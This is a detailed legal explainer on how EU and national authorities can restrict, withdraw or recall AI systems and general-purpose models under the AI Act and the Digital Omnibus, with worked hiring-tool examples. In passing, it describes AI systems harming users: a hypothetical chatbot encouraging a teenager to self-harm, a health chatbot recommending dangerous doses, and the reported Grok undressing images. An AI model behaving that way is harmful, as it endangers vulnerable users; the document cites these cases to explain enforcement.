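# EU AI Act powers to restrict, withdraw or recall AI systems and general-purpose models

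## What are the powers to restrict, withdraw and recall AI, and who holds them?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and places duties on the companies that develop the most capable models. It also gives public authorities powers to limit the supply of AI on the European market, stop further supply, or take AI back from organisations that already use it. These powers apply to any company that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it is based, and authorities have been able to use them since 2 August 2026.

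National regulators enforce the Act for most AI systems, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces it for certain others. Only the Commission can act against the general-purpose models on which AI systems are built.

### Three measures from product law

The Act treats AI as a product. Products such as kettles and toys may be sold in the EU only if they meet EU safety rules, and national inspectors can remove them from sale if they do not. The Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), is the general law on such enforcement. Its Article 16 requires authorities to take "appropriate measures" against products that, in normal or foreseeable use, endanger users or break the applicable rules.

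The EU applies its existing Market Surveillance Regulation to AI systems rather than having a separate inspection code for them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's working copy, reproduces the full amended Act with the changes marked. Under Article 74(1) of the Act, every mention of a "product" in the regulation also covers an AI system, and the regulation's duties on manufacturers and sellers extend to AI "operators". Operators include the provider, who develops and supplies the AI, and the deployer, who uses it professionally.

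Suppose an electric kettle has a handle that can melt. A restriction might let shops keep selling it only with a new handle. A withdrawal stops kettles in warehouses and shops from reaching new users, but leaves those already in people's kitchens. A recall requires the maker to get those back too.

The same measures apply to a tool that ranks job applicants, for example. A restriction might require the provider to switch off one feature or stop offering the tool for one purpose. A withdrawal prevents new employers from buying the tool, while a recall also takes it away from employers who already have it.

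Article 3 of the Act contains the legal definitions:

- **Making available on the market** (point 10) means supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model commercially, "for distribution or use on the Union market", whether or not anyone pays for it. A chatbot that costs nothing to use can therefore count.
- **Withdrawal** (point 17) is "any measure aiming to prevent an AI system in the supply chain" from "being made available on the market".
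- **Recall** (point 16) is any measure that aims at the system's "return to the provider", or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have.

The Act does not define "restriction". Its enforcement articles allow an authority to "prohibit or restrict" the making available of a system, so the term's meaning depends on the definition of making available in point 10.

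The definition of withdrawal is the usual product-law wording with "product" changed to "AI system". The definition of recall is wider than the product-law version it is based on. In a 2013 Commission proposal on product policing, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2013)75*, recall meant getting a product back from the end user. The AI Act adds disabling, because software isn't physically returned to its maker. It also replaces the end user with the deployer, and a person who uses a chatbot at home is not a deployer. Read strictly, recall therefore concerns systems used by businesses and public bodies, though a provider that disables a system on its own servers may well cut off everyone. Both definitions (points 16 and 17) mention only AI systems, not models, which makes it harder to say what withdrawing a model involves.

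Because the Act is product law, it does not cover research, testing or development before an AI system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also does not cover AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so no authority can use it to withdraw them.

### Systems and models

ChatGPT is an AI system, and the GPT model that generates its answers is a general-purpose model. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems.

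One model usually underlies many products. An airline might pay for access to the GPT model that ChatGPT uses and build an assistant that rebooks passengers, making the airline the provider of a separate AI system. If a national authority ordered the assistant off the market, ChatGPT and the model would not be affected, but an order against the model could affect everything that runs on it, including the assistant and ChatGPT. This is the main reason the Act puts powers over models in a separate set of articles, 88 to 94, and gives them to a single enforcer. According to *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm CMS, national authorities use the measures in the Market Surveillance Regulation, while the AI Office's powers over models are not limited to those measures.

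Providers of some general-purpose models have extra duties because their models present "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that use the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as examples.

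Under Article 51, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission judges it equivalent and designates it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from independent experts. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Providers of models in this category must test them adversarially (by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against theft and attack.

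"High-risk" is a separate label that applies only to systems, so even the largest language model is not itself high-risk in this sense. A system is high-risk if it serves a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or migration control, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the laws in Annex I. A simple program that sorts CVs can therefore be high-risk.

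### The institutions

**Market surveillance authorities** are the national bodies that police AI systems. Each member state must appoint at least one, and for some sectors the Act points to an existing supervisor, such as the financial regulator for AI that banks use in their financial services. Several countries have been slow to appoint authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, an undated web page older than the July 2026 amendments, lists contact points for only eight of the 27 member states, three of them provisional. The list may have grown since, but in its August 2026 announcement the Commission still said that effective enforcement depended on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

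**The AI Office** is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act at EU level. Under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office mean the Commission, so the Office is not a separate agency. For general-purpose models, Article 88 gives the powers to the Commission and requires it to entrust the work to the Office.

**The European Artificial Intelligence Board** consists of one representative per member state. It advises the Commission and national authorities and helps them apply the Act consistently, but it cannot order the removal of any system or model from the market. The AI Office attends its meetings without a vote and runs its secretariat.

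**The scientific panel** is a group of 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. National authorities can also ask for its help. The panel has no power to remove AI systems or models from the market.

A fifth body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, is the EU institutions' privacy regulator and also acts as the market surveillance authority for the AI they use.

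### What the Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the law a week before enforcement began. It came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its largest effect was to delay the requirements for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in the listed uses and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those in regulated products. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had wanted the start date to depend on its own finding that the standards were ready, but Parliament and the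 member states insisted on fixed dates. The Omnibus also prohibited AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. It gave the AI Office exclusive competence over certain AI systems, with its own powers to investigate and sanction. It also added machinery to the list of products, such as cars, trains and aircraft, that are governed almost entirely by their own sectoral laws. The AI Act's removal powers therefore do not apply to AI in those products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 93, which sets out the power over models.

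### Who can act, and from when

| Who can act | Against what | Under which article | From what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | Systems in breach of the prohibitions | 79 | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the two new prohibitions |
| Market surveillance authorities | Systems in breach of the transparency rules, such as unlabelled deepfakes | 79 | 2 August 2026 |
| Market surveillance authorities | High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | 79, 80, 82, 83 | Powers from 2 August 2026; requirements from 2 December 2027 |
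| Market surveillance authorities | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as toys | 79, 82, 83, or an equivalent procedure in the product's own law | Powers from 2 August 2026; requirements from 2 August 2028 |
| AI Office | Certain systems whose provider also makes the model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines | 75 to 75d | 2 August 2026; the later dates above apply to the new prohibitions and high-risk requirements |
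| Commission, through the AI Office | General-purpose models | 93 | 2 August 2026; models marketed before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | Systems that EU institutions use | 74(9), with 79 to 83 | As for market surveillance authorities |

The powers over AI systems apply well before most of the rules they are meant to enforce. In December 2026 a national authority can act against software that reads employees' emotions from their faces, because the Act prohibits that practice unless the purpose is medical or safety-related. It can also act against a chatbot that fails to tell people they are talking to a machine. It cannot yet remove a CV-sorting program for poor data quality or weak human oversight, because those requirements do not apply until December 2027.

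Many existing high-risk systems will be exempt even after the requirements start. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union extend this exemption to new units of the same type and model, if the provider lawfully supplied at least one unit before the requirements started. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The prohibitions have no such exemption for older systems.

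Duties for providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Providers have had to comply from the day of release for models released after that date, and have until August 2027 to comply for older models. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year after the duties began, as Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

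## How can a national authority take an AI system off the market?

Under Article 79 of the Act, a market surveillance authority first orders the company responsible for an AI system to fix it or take it off the market. The authority imposes a ban, withdrawal or recall itself only if the company does too little. Article 80 adapts this procedure for systems that the provider has wrongly classed as not high-risk, Article 82 for systems that follow the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 for missing paperwork.

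Because the high-risk requirements are postponed, these powers currently reach much less far than their wording suggests.

### Article 79, step by step

*Article 79*, a page on the European Commission's help site for the Act, gives the text of the procedure. When an authority has "sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. That reason may come from the authority's own checks or from a complaint. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain, even if the system has never affected them.

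The evaluation covers every requirement and obligation in the Act, not only the one that prompted it. An authority that examines a companion chatbot because it seems to harm teenagers might also find that the chatbot does not tell users they are talking to a machine. The authority must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must also inform and work with the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body, which deals with discrimination.

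If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. Except in urgent cases, it must hear the operator first. The authority sets the operator's deadline, which can be no longer than 15 working days, or less if the law on that type of product sets a shorter limit. Article 79 sets no time limit for the evaluation that comes before the order. A provider can add a missing notice to a chatbot within 15 working days, but probably can't collect better training data, retrain a model and test the result. An order to correct that kind of fault may therefore force the provider to suspend supply in the meantime.

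The order goes to "the relevant operator", which need not be the provider. For example, if the provider of a hiring tool is outside the EU and does not respond, an authority could order employers to stop using it. An operator that receives an order must correct the fault in every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU.

If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can choose to prohibit or restrict supply of the system, withdraw it or recall it. The measures apply only in its own national market, so a provider that defies one authority may be able to keep selling in other countries until their authorities act too. The measures are provisional because other member states and the Commission can still challenge them.

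The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of its measures without undue delay. The notification identifies the system and its supply chain, describes the alleged breach and the risk, states what measures the authority has taken and for how long, and includes the operator's arguments. Article 79(6), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, also requires the authority to say whether the breach has any of four causes:

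- a prohibited practice
- a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements
- a flaw in the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance
- a breach of the transparency rules in Article 50

If the breach extends beyond the authority's own country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states when it orders the operator to act.

### Misclassified, compliant and undocumented systems

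**Article 80** covers providers who wrongly decide that their system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. This exception excludes systems that profile people by automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as performance at work. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which authorities can search for doubtful cases.

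An authority can use Article 80 if it has sufficient reason to think that the system's classification is wrong, even if it does not suspect that the system is dangerous. If its evaluation confirms the error, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements by a date it sets. Article 80 does not repeat the 15-day maximum, perhaps because a provider that has done none of the work would need much longer. If the provider does not take adequate action by the deadline, the authority takes the provisional measures in Article 79(5). The provider also faces fines for missing the deadline and for misclassifying the system to avoid the requirements.

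**Article 82** covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. For example, a medical triage tool might pass every required test but perform badly on a group of patients nobody thought to test. Unlike Article 79, Article 82 also covers risks to "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority must consult the body that protects fundamental rights, then order the operator to remove the risk. Article 82 has no provision for an operator that refuses. The authority would probably have to use Article 16(5) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires it to restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall a product if the risk persists.

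**Article 83** covers formal requirements, and the authority does not have to show any danger to use it. High-risk systems must carry the CE mark, the symbol with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. The article applies if the mark is missing or misused, or if the declaration of conformity is missing or incorrectly drawn up. It also applies if the provider has not registered the system, has no technical documentation, or has not appointed an authorised representative in the EU where it needs one. The authority orders the provider to correct the problem. If the problem persists, the authority must restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the system.

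| Article | What the authority must find | What it orders first | Deadline | If the operator does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | A system suspected of presenting a risk breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw or recall the system | At most 15 working days | Authority restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls it on the national market |
| 80 | The provider wrongly classed a system as not high-risk | Meet the high-risk requirements | Set by the authority | As under Article 79, plus fines |
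| 82 | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Remove the risk | Set by the authority | Not specified |
| 83 | A mark, document, registration or representative is missing or incorrect | Correct the problem | Set by the authority | Authority restricts, prohibits, withdraws or recalls the system |

### What an authority can demand and inspect

Authorities get most of their investigative powers from the Market Surveillance Regulation. Article 14(4) of the consolidated text (European Union, 2024) lists eleven powers that every member state must give them. They can demand documents, technical specifications and data, as well as access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. They can ask who distributes a product and who owns the website that offers it. They can also enter business premises and carry out unannounced inspections.

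Authorities can obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. For AI, this could mean opening an ordinary customer account and running hundreds of invented CVs through a hiring tool, so that the provider cannot prepare a separate version for the inspectors. Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities inspect and sample remotely. National procedure will affect how quickly they can act, because a member state may require an authority to work through another public body or get a court's approval.

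The AI Act adds further powers for high-risk systems. Under Article 74(12), a provider must give the authority full access to the documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test the system, as far as the authority needs them for its work. Source code is harder to obtain. Article 74(13) requires a reasoned request and sets two conditions:

- The authority needs the code to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
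- Tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

A hiring tool often runs on another company's general-purpose model, and the tool's provider may know little about how that model works. If an authority cannot complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to get that information from the model's provider. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The Market Surveillance Regulation sets the same limit when an authority asks its counterpart in another member state for evidence available there.

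In December 2026 the additional powers are of little use. Access to source code depends on requirements that do not apply yet. The Omnibus also postponed the duties to write technical documentation and keep logs, so an authority may ask for a file that the provider never had to create. Until December 2027 authorities will have to rely mainly on their own testing and whatever records companies keep.

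Article 16(3) of the Market Surveillance Regulation gives authorities more possible orders than Article 79 of the AI Act does. They can require an operator to make a product inoperable, alert the public, add warnings or meet conditions before selling it. They can require warnings or conditions only if the product is dangerous only in certain circumstances or only to certain users.

An authority's power over websites may be its most practical one against a provider with no presence in the EU. If a product presents a serious risk and nothing else would eliminate that risk, the authority can order a website to remove content about the product or show visitors a warning. If the order has no effect, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

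### Removal without an Article 79 order

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, without waiting for an authority to act. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the market surveillance authority. Distributors have a similar duty under Article 24. These duties could matter more than formal orders, because a provider will often learn of a fault before any authority does. However, the Omnibus postponed them along with the high-risk requirements.

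Some product laws have their own removal procedures. Under Article 74(4), Articles 79 to 83 do not apply to AI related to products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices if the law on those products already has procedures with "an equivalent level of protection" and the same objective. The authority that normally oversees the product then uses the procedure in that law. For an AI system that reads X-rays, that authority would usually be the medical device regulator.

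It may be open to dispute whether a product law has the same objective. Toy safety law protects children's health and safety. The AI Act would prohibit a talking toy that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The toy procedure seems adequate if that harm is physical, but if the main concern is the child's privacy or dignity, an authority could argue that toy law has a different objective and that Article 79 still applies.

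### What counts as a breach in December 2026

The prohibitions in Article 5 are the strongest basis for an order today. They cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, some forms of social scoring, crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits, facial recognition databases built by indiscriminate scraping, and several uses of biometric data. Denmark's digital agency has finished its first inspections of companies for such practices, in telemarketing among other sectors (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

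The new ban on "nudification" and child sexual abuse material has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and it covers more than apps made for that purpose. A provider also breaks the rule if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome of its system's design and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. Under the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently less likely. An authority could therefore order a general image generator off the market because its filters are poor. The ban is close to a safety requirement in this respect, and it applies a year before the high-risk requirements do.

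The other main group of rules is in Article 50. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period for older generative systems also ended on 2 December, so their providers must now mark output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with €35 million or 7% for a prohibited practice.

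It is less clear whether an authority can remove a system only because a label is missing. The procedure in Article 79 starts with a suspected risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and an unlabelled holiday picture poses little such risk. But Article 79(6) lists breaches of Article 50's transparency rules among the causes that an authority must report, so the legislators clearly expected some of these cases to go through the procedure. Article 16 of the Market Surveillance Regulation offers another route, because it requires measures against any product that breaks the applicable rules, whether or not the product is dangerous. Under either route the authority must act proportionately, so it would normally order the provider to add the label and consider withdrawal only if the provider refused.

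Few other rules help an authority take a system off the market. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but poor staff training is not a fault in the system, and Article 79(6) does not mention it.

Authorities have almost no occasion to use Articles 80 and 83 yet. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, an authority can hardly find that a provider misclassified its system. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules on CE marking, declarations and registration, which are in a different part of the Act. Those rules have formally applied since August 2026, but they concern high-risk systems, and no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies.

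#### Can an authority use Article 82 now?

Article 82 raises the same problem, but the answer matters more. If an authority could use the article today, it could act against a dangerous system in a listed use before the requirements apply. Arguably, it can. The article has applied since August 2026, Annex III already lists the uses concerned, and a system with no requirements to meet can be said to comply with them. Article 82 is also meant to catch dangers that the other rules miss.

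The argument against using Article 82 before December 2027 is stronger. The article applies only to a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. The legislators also chose to give providers until that date to meet the requirements for these systems. An authority that used Article 82 to demand better data or closer human oversight sooner would be imposing the postponed requirements early.

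If the danger is physical, an authority can instead rely on Article 16(1) of the Market Surveillance Regulation, which requires measures against a product that is liable to compromise "the health or safety of users", even if the product breaks no rule. An authority could use it, for example, against a health chatbot that recommends dangerous doses of medicine. Article 74(1) of the AI Act applies the regulation to all AI systems that the Act covers, with no exception for Article 16. The authority therefore seems to have a better case than a provider who objects that Article 82 is the specific rule for compliant AI and covers only high-risk systems. Article 16(1) does not extend to fundamental rights, however. Until December 2027, an authority has no clear power under the Act to remove a system that discriminates, unless the system also breaches a prohibition or a transparency rule.

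#### How far does the exemption for older systems go?

Part of this gap will remain after 2027 because Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems from the requirements until their design changes significantly. If one unit of a system is supplied before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units, so providers have a reason to launch before then.

The Act does not define what counts as a significant change in design. This will matter for software that providers update every few weeks. A new colour scheme surely does not count and a new underlying model probably does, but regular retraining on recent data could be argued either way.

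The scope of the exemption is also uncertain. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to operators of these older systems only after a significant change, except for the prohibitions, which apply regardless. Read literally, this would also protect operators from orders under Article 82. The Omnibus recital is narrower and refers to sparing them additional obligations, requirements and certification. An authority could argue that the exemption frees a provider from redesigning an old system but does not allow it to keep selling a dangerous one.

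### Two hiring tools compared

Suppose a company in Lisbon sells employers a tool that scores video interviews. The tool analyses each applicant's face and voice, and lowers the score of anyone it classifies as anxious. The company built the emotion software itself and does not make a general-purpose model, so the Portuguese authority, not the AI Office, handles the case.

In December 2026 a rejected applicant complains. The authority opens a customer account, submits test interviews and finds that the tool rates emotions. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI that infers emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The company would have a weak defence if it argued that applicants do not work for the employer yet, because the Commission's guidelines on the prohibitions treat recruitment as part of the workplace. Those guidelines do not bind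 courts.

After hearing from the company, the authority orders it to remove the emotion score or withdraw the tool within 15 working days. The company must do this for its customers in Spain and France as well as Portugal. If it refuses, the authority can prohibit sales in Portugal and order a recall, which would probably mean disabling the accounts of Portuguese employers. The authority must then notify the Commission and the other member states.

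Suppose the company removes the emotion score, and the remaining tool only ranks CVs but marks down women who have taken career breaks. In December 2026 the authority cannot order its removal for that reason, because ranking CVs is not in itself a prohibited practice, the requirement to look for bias in training data does not apply yet, and discrimination is not a danger to users' health or safety. Data protection and equality law still apply, and may give an applicant or another regulator a claim against the employer.

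In January 2028, the authority's powers depend on when the tool first went on sale. If the company launches it that month, the tool is high-risk and must meet all the requirements. The authority can demand its documentation and training data, and can order correction or withdrawal if the company did not examine the data for bias. If the company claims that the tool only does preparatory work, the authority can use Article 80, and the claim should fail because the tool profiles applicants. Article 83 applies if the CE mark is missing. If the company has met every requirement and the tool still disadvantages women, the authority can use Article 82.

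If the company had been selling the same CV-ranking tool since 2025 without significantly changing its design, the requirements would not apply, even to a customer who first buys it in January 2028. The emotion score would still be illegal, no matter when the tool was first sold.

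## Which AI systems can the AI Office itself order off the market?

The Portuguese authority supervised the Lisbon company because the company did not make a general-purpose model. If the company had built its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would have handled the case, and the Portuguese authority could not have ordered the company to withdraw the tool.

Article 75(1), as amended by the Digital Omnibus, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" to enforce the Act against AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and against systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The Office has had this competence since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

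### Systems that run on their provider's own model

The 2024 version of the Act already let the AI Office supervise such systems, as the struck-out text in Osborne Clarke's copy shows, but not exclusively. The Omnibus made that role exclusive and extended it to systems whose provider belongs to the same "undertaking" as the model's developer. In EU law, an undertaking is roughly a group of companies under common control, so a developer cannot change its regulator by putting the model in one subsidiary and the chatbot in another.

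The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union justify the change on the grounds that the Commission already has sole authority over models and that these systems reach many people. There is also a practical argument for it. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the cause may be the model's training or the instructions and filters the developer added. An authority that can examine only the system might never find out which was responsible.

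Some systems will be hard to classify. For example, a company might build an assistant that sends easy questions to its own small model and hard ones to a rival's large model. Article 75(1) does not settle whether that assistant runs on its provider's model, and the company could change the share of questions sent to each model at any time.

The AI Office has competence over deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. The national authority therefore supervises an employer that misuses ChatGPT to screen applicants, even though the AI Office supervises OpenAI for ChatGPT itself.

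### Systems inside very large platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, puts its strictest duties on services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. The Commission already enforces those duties, so the Omnibus also gave it supervision of the AI inside these services, regardless of who developed the model. If a designated social network licensed its assistant from an outside company, the AI Office would still supervise the assistant.

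Grok, the assistant on X, is the obvious example. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images and treats the Commission's investigation as a test of the DSA. Since 2 December, the AI Act has also prohibited systems without adequate safeguards against such images. Only the AI Office can enforce that ban against the provider of Grok on X.

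As a result, gaps in national enforcement matter less for Grok than for a small nudification app that runs on someone else's model, because national authorities remain responsible for the app. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had raised concerns about Belgium, Austria and Croatia, which still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban.

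The DSA and the AI Act stay separate even though the Commission enforces both. Under the Omnibus recitals, the risk assessments and audits that platforms carry out for the DSA are the "first point of entry" for assessing their AI, though the AI Office can still pursue breaches of the AI Act. Officials may use information from a case under one law in a case under the other only if the company agrees. Without X's agreement, the staff investigating it under the DSA therefore can't hand their file to the AI Office, which may have to ask for the same documents again.

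### The exceptions

Article 75(1) returns some own-model systems to national authorities. The recitals give specialised supervision in certain sectors as the main reason.

The first exception covers AI related to the regulated products in Annex I, such as toys, medical devices and cars. If a model developer sells a talking toy that runs on its own model, the toy regulator remains responsible for it. The exception is not limited to high-risk systems, and it could be broader than it seems because Annex I also includes radio equipment law, which covers most wireless devices. A voice assistant built into a smart speaker is arguably "related to" such a product. If so, a national authority would supervise the assistant in the speaker, while the AI Office would supervise the same assistant on the web.

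National authorities also keep control over AI systems that serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Even if the developer of a leading model builds such a system itself, the Commission could act only against the model. This is odd if the aim was to give the Commission the systems with the widest impact, since a failure in one country's grid can spread to its neighbours, while a national authority's own measures apply only in its own country.

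The Act's exemption for police forces, border agencies and banks seems to contain a drafting error. It covers systems "provided by law enforcement authorities, border management authorities and financial institutions", but only insofar as they fall under Article 74(6), which concerns financial institutions alone. Police and border systems fall under Article 74(8), which assigns them to data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies. Read literally, the exemption would never cover a police system. A court would probably correct the reference, because otherwise the words about police and border agencies would have no effect.

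This exception applies only if the system is "provided" by the police force or bank itself, and few of them make general-purpose models. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE, describes the exception more broadly than the legal text does, as covering systems "used for" law enforcement. If a model developer sells banks a credit-scoring tool, the developer answers to the AI Office for the tool, and each bank answers to its financial supervisor for how it uses the tool.

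The last exception covers the administration of justice, meaning tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. It keeps the Commission, an executive body, from deciding which software a national court may use. The same point of Annex III lists systems intended to influence elections, but the exception does not cover them, so the AI Office could act against a model developer that sold its own voter-persuasion tool.

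None of these exceptions applies to AI in very large platforms. For example, if a model developer makes a symptom checker that counts as a medical device, the medical device regulator remains responsible for it as a separate app. But on the wording of Article 75(1), responsibility moves to the AI Office if the symptom checker is built into a designated search engine.

### From first request to final decision

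The AI Office can act on its own initiative, on a complaint or at a national authority's request. It may use its investigative powers before it formally opens a case. It needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" to open one, and it must notify the company. Article 75a requires only a suspected breach, whereas national authorities must suspect a risk to start an Article 79 evaluation. The Office can therefore pursue a missing AI label without first arguing that the unlabelled content endangers anyone.

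The AI Office can ask a company for information in two ways. The company may ignore a **simple request**, but any answer it gives must be correct. It must answer a **decision**, which it can challenge before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A company that gives an incorrect or misleading answer can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the Office asked by decision, the same fine applies to incomplete answers. The Office can use either method to request the training data and source code of high-risk systems, under the same conditions as national authorities.

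The Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it, and keep relevant data and documents. The duty to keep records may be especially useful because a provider can change a hosted chatbot overnight, leaving investigators with a different version from the one that led to the complaint.

During an inspection, officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a court's approval, the judge can check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot demand the Office's case file or decide whether the inspection is necessary. These powers are less useful against a developer whose engineers and servers are in California. The Office can still inspect remotely and appoint outside experts to help.

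Before finding a breach, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and explain which measures it is considering. It may also hold a structured dialogue. The company can offer commitments, such as adding an age check and stronger filters to a companion chatbot. Under Article 75b, the Office can make these commitments binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments, or the decision was based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

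If the Office finds a breach and has not accepted commitments, it must adopt a non-compliance decision. Where relevant, the decision orders the company to comply "within a reasonable period", and the company must report what it has done. Article 75c does not include the 15-working-day limit in Article 79. The Office must publish the decision with the company's name, and can reclaim the full cost of its work from the company.

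The maximum fines are the same as in national cases. A company that disobeys an order faces the lower maximum, which is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office can fine a company for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, even one that the general list of fines omits. Its powers under Article 75c expire five years after the breach or, if the breach is continuing, five years after it ends.

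The Office can press a company to comply by imposing periodic penalties for each day that it fails to submit to an investigation, answer a binding request, keep its commitments or carry out corrective action. The daily cap is 5% of the company's "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. It is unclear whether "daily" applies to income alone or to turnover as well. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, 5% of average daily turnover is about €1.4 million a day. Five percent of annual turnover would be €500 million a day, or a whole year's turnover in 20 days. The penalties must be proportionate, so the lower figure is surely the intended one. At that rate, a company would have to defy an order for about 219 days before the penalties equalled a fine of 3% of its annual turnover.

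The European Commission has issued more detailed rules of procedure only for general-purpose models. Its *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026) covers evaluations of these models and fines on their providers, but not proceedings under Articles 75a to 75c.

### Where the power to withdraw or recall comes from

Articles 75a to 75c do not mention withdrawal or recall. The power comes from combining them with the Market Surveillance Regulation.

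Article 75a(1) gives the AI Office the powers in Article 16(3) of that regulation. These include ordering a company to stop supplying a product, to withdraw or recall it immediately, or to make it inoperable. Article 75c(3) requires the Office, where relevant, to order "the necessary measures to ensure compliance" when it finds a breach. So if nothing milder would end the breach, the Office can order the provider to withdraw or recall the system in its non-compliance decision. If the provider refuses, the Office can itself prohibit or restrict supply under Article 14(4)(h) of the regulation.

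Two other passages confirm that the legislators intended this. Article 75(1d) requires the Office to notify national authorities before "a decision to withdraw or recall", and an Omnibus recital lists withdrawal and recall among the possible steps in a case.

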